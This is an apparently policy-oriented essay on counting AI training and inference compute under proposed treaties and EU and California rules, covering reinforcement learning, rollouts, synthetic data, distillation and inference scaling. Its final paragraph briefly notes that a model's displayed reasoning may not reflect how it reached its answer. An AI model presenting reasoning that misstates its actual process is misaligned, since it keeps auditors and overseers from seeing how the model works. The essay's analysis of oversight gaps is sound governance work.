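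Cursor said it used 20 times as much reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 as for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining had, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied. For Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, Cursor switched to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that additional training and reinforcement learning account for 85 percent of that model's compute. If the other 15 percent is Moonshot's work, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute to improve the base model as Moonshot used to create it.

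| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, tasks at a computer's command line | 47.3% | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, repairs to real software | 65.1% | 73.7% | 79.8% |
| CursorBench 3, requests from Cursor's own engineers | 36.0% | 61.3% | – |
| CursorBench 3.1, a harder version | – | 52.2% | 63.2% |

Cursor ran its tests of Kimi K2.5 in its own software, which may have put the model at a disadvantage. Moonshot reported that the model scored 50.8 percent on Terminal-Bench and 73.0 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2 barely improved on the SWE-bench figure, but Composer 2.5 clearly beats both. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 scores about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on both tests, though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was well ahead on Terminal-Bench at 82.7 percent.

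Cursor's figures don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the company first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large body of text that was mostly code. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, its researchers gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining and then ran identical reinforcement learning on each. The copies that predicted Cursor's own code better also scored higher after reinforcement learning. So some of the gain comes from continued pretraining, which a treaty might classify as either pretraining or post-training.

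### How far the gains go

Pretraining has well-measured scaling curves, and Khatri and colleagues tried to produce the same for reinforcement learning. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights that learned to solve mathematics problems, and measured how often it solved 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The success rate R after an amount of compute C followed an S-shaped curve:

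R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. With B at 2, about what the researchers measured for their own training recipe in one comparison, a developer gets half of the gain at M, 90 percent at three times M and 99 percent at ten times M. Compute beyond that adds almost nothing. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and it closely predicted the second half.

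The curve applies to one model and one set of training problems, and its ceiling moved when the researchers changed other parts of the setup. The 8-billion-weight model's ceiling rose from 52 to 61 percent when they switched to more precise arithmetic in its final layer. Larger batches of problems, longer attempts and a larger model also raised the ceiling. The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, uses about 17 billion weights at a time and passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This is good evidence that pretraining still matters, since the larger model took more compute to pretrain. Khatri and colleagues leave open how the best result depends on pretraining compute, which a treaty's drafters would most like to know.

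Ord used OpenAI's published charts for o1 and o3 to estimate how much compute a given gain requires. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised o1's score on AIME from about 33 to 66 percent, while a hundred times more inference raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so 10,000 times more of it is worth about as much as 100 times more inference. Later data from o3 fit this pattern, with 10,000 times more reinforcement learning raising the score from about 26 to 88 percent.

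The comparison with pretraining is even less favourable to reinforcement learning. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining compute, or about a hundredfold per generation. Ord combines this with two estimates of the trade-off between inference and training compute, and calculates that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one generation. Scaling it was still worthwhile at first because it started from so little compute. Raising it from 1 to 10 percent of pretraining compute increases total training compute by about 9 percent, and raising it from 10 to 100 percent not quite doubles the total. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before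 further scaling required too much compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution, because Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts without numbers. The slope also depends on the algorithm. On comparable tests, the recipe by Khatri and colleagues gains more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as the method DeepSeek used, although at far smaller scales than OpenAI's. If this held at the frontier, Ord's 10,000 would become 100, because doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases required.

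Results from 2026 are inconclusive. Composer 1.5 is the closest to a clean test, because it had 20 times as much reinforcement learning as Composer 1 on the same base model. It scored 6 to 9 points higher on the three tests in Cursor's technical report. At Ord's rate for AIME, the gain would be about 21 points. Coding tests may be harder to improve on, but the result doesn't support the idea that returns have become much better. Composer 2.5 gained a similar amount over Composer 2 on the public tests, but Cursor doesn't give the increase in compute. It also changed other things, including using 25 times as many synthetic tasks and a new way of correcting individual mistakes. Cursor had to keep creating harder tasks during the run because the model was solving most of the existing ones.

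OpenAI and Cursor have also gone back to pretraining. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI has fixed the problems that held up its pretraining, and Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. The companies with the most experience of post-training evidently don't regard it as a full substitute for a larger base model.

### Does post-training only bring out what was already there?

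Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning adds no capability. On this view, often called elicitation, the pretrained model can already produce the right solution, and reinforcement learning only makes it do so more often. If they are right, a cap on pretraining would also limit what later training could achieve, however much compute a developer used for it.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek lean this way, concluding that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". They note that V3's pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The training method also supports this view. It scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so the model learns nothing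 from a group in which every attempt fails. R1's small gain on tests of factual knowledge is further evidence, since a model can hardly acquire such knowledge by practising mathematics.

One test of the theory is to give the model several attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only draws out abilities the model already has, the average success rate should rise but this best-of-several score should stay flat, because the set of problems the model can solve wouldn't grow. Cursor's researchers tracked both scores on held-out problems during Composer 2's reinforcement learning, and both rose. They conclude in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* that training was "not merely reweighting a fixed pool of reasoning paths". Continued pretraining can't explain the rise, because it had finished before the measurements began.

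One weakness of this evidence is that a test with only a few attempts can make a rare ability look new. For example, the base model might find a solution once in a million attempts and the trained model once in ten. Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning has let models complete tasks that earlier ones couldn't complete with any amount of extra inference, including many of the long software tasks set by the evaluation group METR. Khatri and colleagues also describe ProRL, a project that trained a model of only 1.5 billion weights for 16,000 chip-hours. Its researchers reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities, and the small model rivalled larger ones on some tests.

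I think the distinction matters less for a treaty than for theory. A government worries about what a model will do in a realistic number of attempts, and an ability that appears once in a million tries is close to no ability. It matters more whether each base model has a fixed ceiling. The 8-billion-weight model's ceiling moved by nine points with a change in arithmetic, so even where a ceiling exists, measuring it with today's methods doesn't show where it will be with next year's.

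### What a cap on pretraining would leave open

DeepSeek's base model, V3, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, which would have broken MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on new training. But even a cap at V3's size would have allowed everything DeepSeek did to turn V3 into R1, if it covered only pretraining. It would probably also have allowed Cursor's Composer 2.5, a coding model level with Opus 4.7 on two public tests, at least if Cursor's continued pretraining counted as post-training. Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5, which uses 32 billion weights at a time. If Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2.5 on about as much text as DeepSeek used, the base took just under 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Cursor's additional training took about 1.6 × 10²⁵.

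A separate cap on post-training would have to be low to prevent the early gains. A cap at MIRI's figure of 10²³ FLOP would have ruled out Composer 2.5, whose post-training used about 160 times as much compute. It would still have allowed R1, which roughly doubled V3's scores in contest mathematics, because DeepSeek's whole effort on R1 used 10²³ FLOP or less. Ord's analysis suggests that post-training yields the largest gains for the money at low levels of spending, where a cap has the least effect.

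Copying the gains to another model takes even less compute. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 worked examples and fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on them in two or three passes. Guo and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models outperformed the originals. Fine-tuning the largest, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, took at most about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the level at which MIRI's agreement would require a developer to report a training run. Sixteen H100s running at 30 percent of peak speed could do it in two weeks.

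## How would post-training be counted against a limit?

Suppose a treaty bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP in total. A developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, then improves it with reinforcement learning. Updating the weights takes 0.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating the rollouts (the attempts the model learns from) takes 1.5 × 10²³. If the treaty counts only pretraining and weight updates, the total is 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP and the model is legal. If it also counts rollouts, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁴ and the model is illegal.

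| What counts | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.0 × 10²³ FLOP | legal |
| Pretraining and weight updates | 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP | legal |
| Pretraining, weight updates and rollouts | 11.0 × 10²³ FLOP | illegal |

If learning from an attempt takes three times as many operations as generating it, these figures describe a developer that generates nine attempts for each one it trains on. With three attempts instead of nine, the total would be exactly 10²⁴. The same question arises under a separate cap on post-training, such as MIRI's 10²³. The weight updates alone use half of that cap, but the updates and rollouts together use twice the cap.

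### Rollouts

A limit that excludes rollouts can miss almost all of the compute. AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ to train on the result. Counting only weight updates would have captured less than 0.2 percent of that compute.

Erben and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero to explain the test they proposed to the European Commission. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games meet the second condition because they would be much less useful for training a different model. Rollouts in a language model's reinforcement learning meet it for the same reason.

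The European Commission adopted a broader rule. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act refers to "cumulative" training compute, and in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission tells developers to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not mention rollouts, but rollouts plainly contribute. Developers need not count the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores rollouts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces it according to this reading. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

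California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As signed in September 2025, the law counts the original training run together with the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It has no explicit rule for rollouts. On an ordinary reading, compute used for reinforcement learning includes them, though a developer close to the threshold would have reason to argue otherwise.

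Both European texts also allow errors larger than the disputed amount in the example. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave operations out of detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. All of the reinforcement learning in the example comes to 18 percent, so the illegal model could be recorded at 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 percent, so a developer could report 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP for the same model and stay within the margin.

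These tolerances suit the AI Act, where a slightly late notification does little harm. A ban needs tighter tolerances, or a buffer below the cap where inspectors already monitor the run. MIRI's draft has such a buffer, since it requires approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP.

### Training data made by another model

Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is text generated by a model. Generating a token (a word or word fragment) takes roughly two operations (FLOP) per active weight, and training on it takes six. Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active weights, generates ten trillion tokens, and the developer trains another model of the same size on the best trillion. Generating the text takes 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the training takes 2.2 × 10²³.

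The European Commission would count both amounts, which together use up nearly all of a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

Erben and colleagues would count only the 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data. They argue that synthetic data resembles human-written data, since the developer can store it and use it to train other models. An auditor can rarely tell which model wrote a text, and the compute used per example depends on how many others the developer discarded. Counting this compute would also put a company that makes its own data at a disadvantage against one that buys the same data. They acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

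The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers cannot reliably separate it from the rest of the public web. This is reasonable for text that a developer happens to collect. But the exemption applies regardless of who generated the data, so a developer could apparently publish its own synthetic data and stop counting the compute used to generate it. Having to share the data with competitors would deter this somewhat, but developers would have much more to gain from the exemption under a treaty that banned larger runs than they do under the AI Act. A treaty could close this gap by exempting only data that someone else generated.

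### A small model taught by a large one

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Erben and colleagues would exclude it too, but would count the inference compute the larger model uses to produce training signals specifically for the smaller one.

When DeepSeek fine-tuned a Llama model on R1's worked examples, the fine-tuning took at most about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, while R1's base model had taken about 3 × 10²⁴. Counting only the fine-tuning would leave out the base model's compute. If that compute counted, any model trained on R1's examples would exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, even if the model were small enough to run on a phone. The same 3 × 10²⁴ would be counted again for each of the six models DeepSeek trained this way. It would also be unclear how far back to count, because DeepSeek's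 own pretraining text included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models.

Leaving out the teacher's training is therefore probably the only workable rule. But under that rule, a treaty that lets people keep using models above the cap also lets developers distill them. The parties could restrict distillation directly through the list of approved training methods in MIRI's draft, but a limit on total FLOP would not restrict it.

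### Failed experiments

A developer usually runs many experiments before the final training run, and neither European text includes their compute. Erben and colleagues regard discarded runs as contributions to the field, much like published research. The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", as well as compute used to test a model's abilities and safety. These exclusions leave out a lot of compute, since Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

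If a developer abandons a run but starts the next one from its saved weights, the Commission counts the earlier compute, because the new model contains the result. The Commission's wording about human lessons fits less well now that AI agents do some of the research. Read literally, it would not exclude an experiment whose lesson only an agent learned and applied. The Commission probably did not intend this, and a better test for a treaty would be whether the experiment's weights or data went into the final model.

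### Many small runs on one model

MIRI's draft has no rule for adding up successive post-training runs, so a developer could do ten runs of 0.9 × 10²³ FLOP each on the same model, for a total of nine times the 10²³ FLOP cap.

The European Commission avoids this by treating everything the original developer does after the large pretraining run starts, including updates after release, as work on the same model. The developer has to monitor the model's total compute throughout its life. Parallel versions also need a rule. If a developer trains two copies separately and then averages their weights, Erben and colleagues would count the shared pretraining once and add the extra training of both copies.

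A running total can only rise, however. If the developer in the opening example counted only weight updates, it would have 0.5 × 10²³ FLOP left. A weekly update of 10²¹ FLOP would use that up in 50 weeks, after which the developer could not train the model further, even to fix a security flaw. A treaty with a running total would need an exception or a small yearly allowance for maintenance.

#### When another company does the training

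The Commission applies a different test when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. The modifier becomes the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

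The Commission chose a fraction so that the rule would treat large and small models alike, since training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. Cursor's work on Composer 2.5 used more than five times the base model's compute, so it would easily exceed the threshold of a third. DeepSeek's work on R1 used only 1 to 3 percent and would have fallen far short if another company had done it, despite the large gains in mathematics. When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach a third, and it can still apply the underlying test of significant change below that level.

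The guidelines also have no rule for successive modifications by different companies. Three companies could modify an open-weight model in turn, each using 30 percent of the model's original training compute, and none would reach the indicative trigger, although the last version would have been trained with nearly twice the original compute.

### One total or a separate cap

With a single limit on all training compute, negotiators don't have to define where pretraining ends or classify cases such as Cursor's continued pretraining of Kimi K2.5. Developers could also divide their allowance as they liked. A developer that pretrained a model with 10²³ FLOP could put nine times as much into reinforcement learning, which may be the better use of the compute.

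Counting all training compute toward a single total works badly for models that already exist. gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to figures that Scher and colleagues cite. That is five times a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, so any further training would be illegal, including a hospital's attempt to adapt the model to medical records. If the treaty counted only compute used after it was signed, the same model could receive another 10²⁴ FLOP of post-training, and the world's strongest models would have the same allowance as a model trained from scratch.

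A separate post-training cap can let developers adapt existing models without allowing them large amounts of compute. MIRI's cap of 10²³ FLOP is about 2 percent of the compute used for gpt-oss-120B. The European Commission's one-third threshold, if used as a cap, would allow 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that model, more than MIRI would allow for an entirely new one. A fixed cap is therefore safer than a fractional one for the largest existing models, because a fraction allows them the most compute. But a cap that applies only to post-training gives developers a reason to relabel post-training as pretraining.

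A treaty could combine the two approaches. New models could have one compute total that includes post-training and rollouts, while each older model could have a lifetime post-training allowance that starts on the day of signature. Inspectors would then not need to reconstruct how older models were trained, which few companies have disclosed. Models with public weights would remain a problem, because anyone can download and modify successive versions, and nobody keeps a shared record of the training added to them. The treaty could require whoever starts a run to count the earlier modifications they know about, but that would catch honest developers more often than dishonest ones.

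### Can anyone count accurately enough?

MIRI concedes that FLOP accounting still contains technical ambiguities, and R1 is an example. Erben and colleagues cited an outside estimate that DeepSeek devoted about 20 percent of its compute to post-training, but by DeepSeek's own figures, post-training used about 5.5 percent as many chip-hours as pretraining.

Even pretraining compute can be counted in two ways. A developer can multiply the number of chips by their speed, running time and rate of use, or calculate the operations from the model's size and the amount of training text. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found an average difference of about 1.4 times. They recommend reporting both figures and using the geometric mean, which would be about 1.18 times the lower one. In the opening example, a pretraining figure of 9 × 10²³ by one method could be nearly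 1.3 × 10²⁴ by the other, a difference larger than all of the reinforcement learning compute. A treaty would have to prescribe the method, because a developer free to choose would report the lower number.

The hardware method has an advantage for post-training because it counts everything the chips did, including rollouts. It cannot easily separate rollouts from weight updates on the same chips, so a rule that counts both is easier to measure than one that counts only updates. But it misses rollouts on other clusters, such as Cursor's.

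Number formats add another ambiguity. Erben and colleagues and the Commission count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with simpler one-bit operations, and Erben and colleagues calculate that the standard compute estimate for such a model could fall by a factor of 38. They derived this factor from energy use rather than a count of operations, so it is only a rough guide. If a treaty adopted it, a developer could train such a model on 38 times as much text under the same cap.

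#### Falling compute requirements

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a more basic criticism of compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. She argued that the relation between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable, that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that fixed thresholds soon become obsolete. Erben and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that a threshold only has to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and that the Commission can separately designate a smaller model as risky. They recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year and raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP, so that regulators are not overwhelmed. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about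 to cross the existing threshold.

That answer doesn't apply to a treaty meant to keep every model below a dangerous level of capability. Such a treaty would have to lower its cap as methods improve, whereas the EU faces pressure to raise its threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the difference between 9.5 × 10²³ and 11 × 10²³ FLOP in the example equals less than two months of progress. The counting rule matters far more for a model like Composer 2.5, where post-training accounts for most of the compute and leaving out rollouts could make the total several times smaller.

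To address this, MIRI proposes slowing the improvement in methods as well, through a list of approved training methods and restrictions on research. MIRI acknowledges that this is still a gamble, because nobody knows whether 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement is signed.

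## How much capability does inference add when a model is used?

Even a limit that covers every weight update and rollout in training does not cover the compute used to run the model afterward. Whoever runs the model can get better results from the same weights by using more inference compute on each task. Recent measurements suggest that 10 to 30 times more inference compute per task can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. This works only up to a ceiling, which depends on the task and has generally risen with newer models.

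### Longer reasoning, more attempts, more agents

The simplest method is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. The extra text lets it break a problem into parts, find a mistake and start again. This is how OpenAI's o1 gained its 60 percentage points on AIME.

A developer can also run many attempts and keep the best one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

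1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Repeated attempts make a weak ability reliable but do little for an ability the model almost entirely lacks. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts and a 99 percent chance in 100. If it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts give it a 1 percent chance.

The developer also needs a way to pick out the correct attempt. Software can run a program against tests or check a formal proof line by line, so it can find one right answer among thousands of wrong ones. Without such a check, the developer can take the most common answer, which helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Reinforcement learning also works less well without a check. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), it suits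 mathematics very well but is hard to apply to creative writing, philosophy or ethics. Extra compute in training and extra compute in use therefore tend to improve a model's performance in the same subjects.

Teams of agents are the most elaborate method. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents in a team can split up a problem and build on each other's partial results, which independent attempts can't do. But they also use inference to read each other's messages.

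### Which tasks benefit, and for how long

The UK's AI Security Institute ran one of the broadest tests of extra inference, described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The test gave up to 12 models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens on seven benchmarks. Models could submit an answer up to 999 times, and in one of the experiment's two versions they were told after each submission whether it was correct.

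Larger inference budgets helped substantially in cybersecurity, research-level mathematics (FrontierMath), command-line tasks (TerminalBench) and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. Gains on other benchmarks were smaller. Repeated submission helped on every benchmark where it was studied. Splitting the budget among parallel attempts worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model changes files or programs as it goes. Newer models scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, so a test at a small budget can miss much of the progress between generations.

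Giving a model more tokens doesn't always improve its results. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), five models tested in four domains generally improved as their runs grew longer, then levelled off or got worse. On individual problems, a model's answer often switched between right and wrong as its token budget increased.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared long agent runs with plain repetition. Four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, worked on fourteen problems that have no known best answer, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. Each session could use up to 100 million tokens. The researchers compared the best solutions found at different budgets and converted the results into Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

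On this scale, making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best adds exactly 400 points on any task. If one batch contains n attempts and another contains m, every attempt is equally likely to be the best overall, so the first batch wins with odds of n to m.

Several agents beat this rate early in their sessions because they could learn from their earlier submissions. Across all tasks combined, every agent had fallen below it by the largest budgets. On one packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, or odds of about 4.6 to 1, and beat ten short sessions by even more. The strongest human contestants in a programming competition kept improving for days and overtook the agents, which Liu and colleagues attribute to people's ability to keep learning about a problem as they work on it.

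### What inference is worth in training compute

Before reasoning models existed, researchers had estimated how far extra inference could substitute for training compute. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI calculated in 2023 that a developer could cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more inference. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that a small model with extra inference could outperform one about fourteen times larger on mathematics problems that the small model could already sometimes solve. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since trained models specifically to use long reasoning.

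Ord turned the early work into a rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. Each tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in pretraining (0.7 of an order of magnitude). By this rule, making up for a tenfold cut in pretraining takes about 27 times as much inference.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026), then a fellow at MIRI, tested how much inference can make up for less training compute in newer models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached 70 percent with 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. The paper reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the token counts give a factor of 14.

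| Estimate | Extra inference to make up for ten times less training |
|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023 | 10 to 100 times |
| Ord's rule of thumb, 2025 | about 27 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, graduate-level science | about 14 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, reasoning over long documents | about 10 times |

The 2026 figures are rough because they compare groups of models that differ in more than training compute. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI released them on the same day and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one, which scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller one, but on tau2-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model gained more.

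In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off as models used more tokens. In later periods, models could generally use more tokens before their scores levelled off, though not on every test.

Training uses compute once, but extra inference uses it on every task, so replacing training with inference helps most when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁵ and makes up the difference with 14 times more inference. If the model is the size of DeepSeek-V3 and a task normally takes 10,000 tokens, the extra inference comes to about 10¹⁶ FLOP per task, which would use up the compute saved on training after roughly 900 million tasks. A popular chatbot would probably handle more tasks than that, so its developer would do better to train more. A government that wants help with a few thousand weapons-design problems would use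 only a tiny fraction of the saved compute.

Inference is also getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, falls by a factor of about 73 a year. Averaging the same data another way gives a factor of 27. At either rate, running a task with 14 times more inference would cost less in a year than running it with the ordinary amount costs today.

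### The Navier–Stokes run

The clearest case of inference adding capability came in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The problem is whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. The agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

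According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company first assigned groups of agents to all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones. It asked some groups to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations always behave well and others to prove that they don't. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

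The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens while solving the problem, and 300 billion across all the problems they tried. OpenAI has not disclosed how many chips or FLOP the agents used, or how much text they read. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Software developer Simon Willison's note on the result prices all 300 billion tokens at $15 million, using the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million, and one of the 100-million-token sessions that Liu and colleagues ran would cost at most $5,000. The session would cost far less in practice, because most of an agent's tokens are text it rereads at a discount.

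The token count allows a rough estimate of the compute. At two operations per active weight, a model with a trillion active weights, about 27 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, would generate 130 billion tokens with 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the chips ran at 10 percent of their peak speed, about 8,300 H100s, or half a percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, could do this in 88 hours. Reading the prompts and messages would increase the total, possibly several times over. Even so, the run probably took about as much compute as a training run near MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, or less. A limit on total inference high enough to allow ordinary customer service would not have stopped it.

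The proof depended on the model as well as on compute. OpenAI used an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which had been in training only since 28 August, and switched the agents to a further-trained version during the run. It cites the model's "step change in performance" as one reason for starting the effort. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an older model using the same number of agents, or with the new model using far fewer. On the easier problem, 100 agents were enough, which suggests that the model mattered a great deal. OpenAI announced no solutions to the other Millennium problems from this effort, although it stopped most of that work early.

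OpenAI's researchers also helped, using its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared the role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", The Straits Times reports. The company had also started after hearing a rumour that outsiders had solved two Millennium problems, which suggested that a solution was within reach. The rumour turned out to be about work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI learned of their approach, and OpenAI says it saw none of their work before they released it.

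### Inference in use and inference inside training

Ord first considers extra inference spent when people use the model. After training, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies of the new model at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated the number in the millions. If every task needs a hundred times more inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once, such as 20,000 instead of two million. The developer could keep all two million going, but each would take a hundred times longer.

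Ord sees several consequences. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do, so governments would have time to study them before they transformed the economy. Stealing a model's weights would be less useful because the thief would still have to pay for inference, and open-weight models would spread dangerous abilities less widely for the same reason. However, developers could divide the work among many smaller data centres, which are harder for governments to track.

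The hundredfold reduction applies only if every task gets the extra inference. A developer who gives a hundred times more inference to one task in a thousand increases total demand by about 10 percent, and can still run about nine tenths as many tasks. Ord points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this matters for misuse, because someone who wants information about biological weapons needs excellent answers to only a few questions, and with enough inference, more models could provide them. High inference costs would therefore slow mass automation much more than they would hinder a small group with one dangerous project.

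Inference has a different effect when it is used during training. If developers repeatedly trained a language model on its own slow, compute-heavy answers, much as AlphaGo Zero trained on the results of its searches, the gain would be in the weights. Every copy would then have the gain while using the ordinary amount of compute, so the developer could run as many copies as before. Ord thinks such a loop might lead to explosive growth in capability, and that outsiders might not see how far a company had got.

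Reinforcement learning already feeds some model output back into training, because it trains models on their own rollouts. Ruiloba Portilla finds only circumstantial evidence that companies do this in repeated cycles. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more text than would be optimal if only training compute mattered. These models take less compute to run, so they are well suited to generating training data, but public data can't show whether companies repeatedly train on that output.

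A limit on all training compute, including rollouts and synthetic data, would cover inference done during training but not inference done when the model is used. Ord doubts that regulators could simply add inference in use to a training threshold, because a threshold is meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and the amount of inference depends on what someone does with the model. In a 2025 essay, he suggests a lower training threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. Leading developers now train nearly all their models to reason at length, so the lower threshold would apply to most of those models.

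### Do training thresholds still work?

*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi of the French institute Inria for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes three gaps in rules based on training. First, a developer can train a model below a legal threshold and use extra inference to match the strongest models, without the scrutiny that applies to them. The paper calls this "threshold decoupling". Second, safety tests with a fixed inference budget can miss what the model does with a larger one. Third, companies often hide a model's reasoning from auditors, and the reasoning they do show may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

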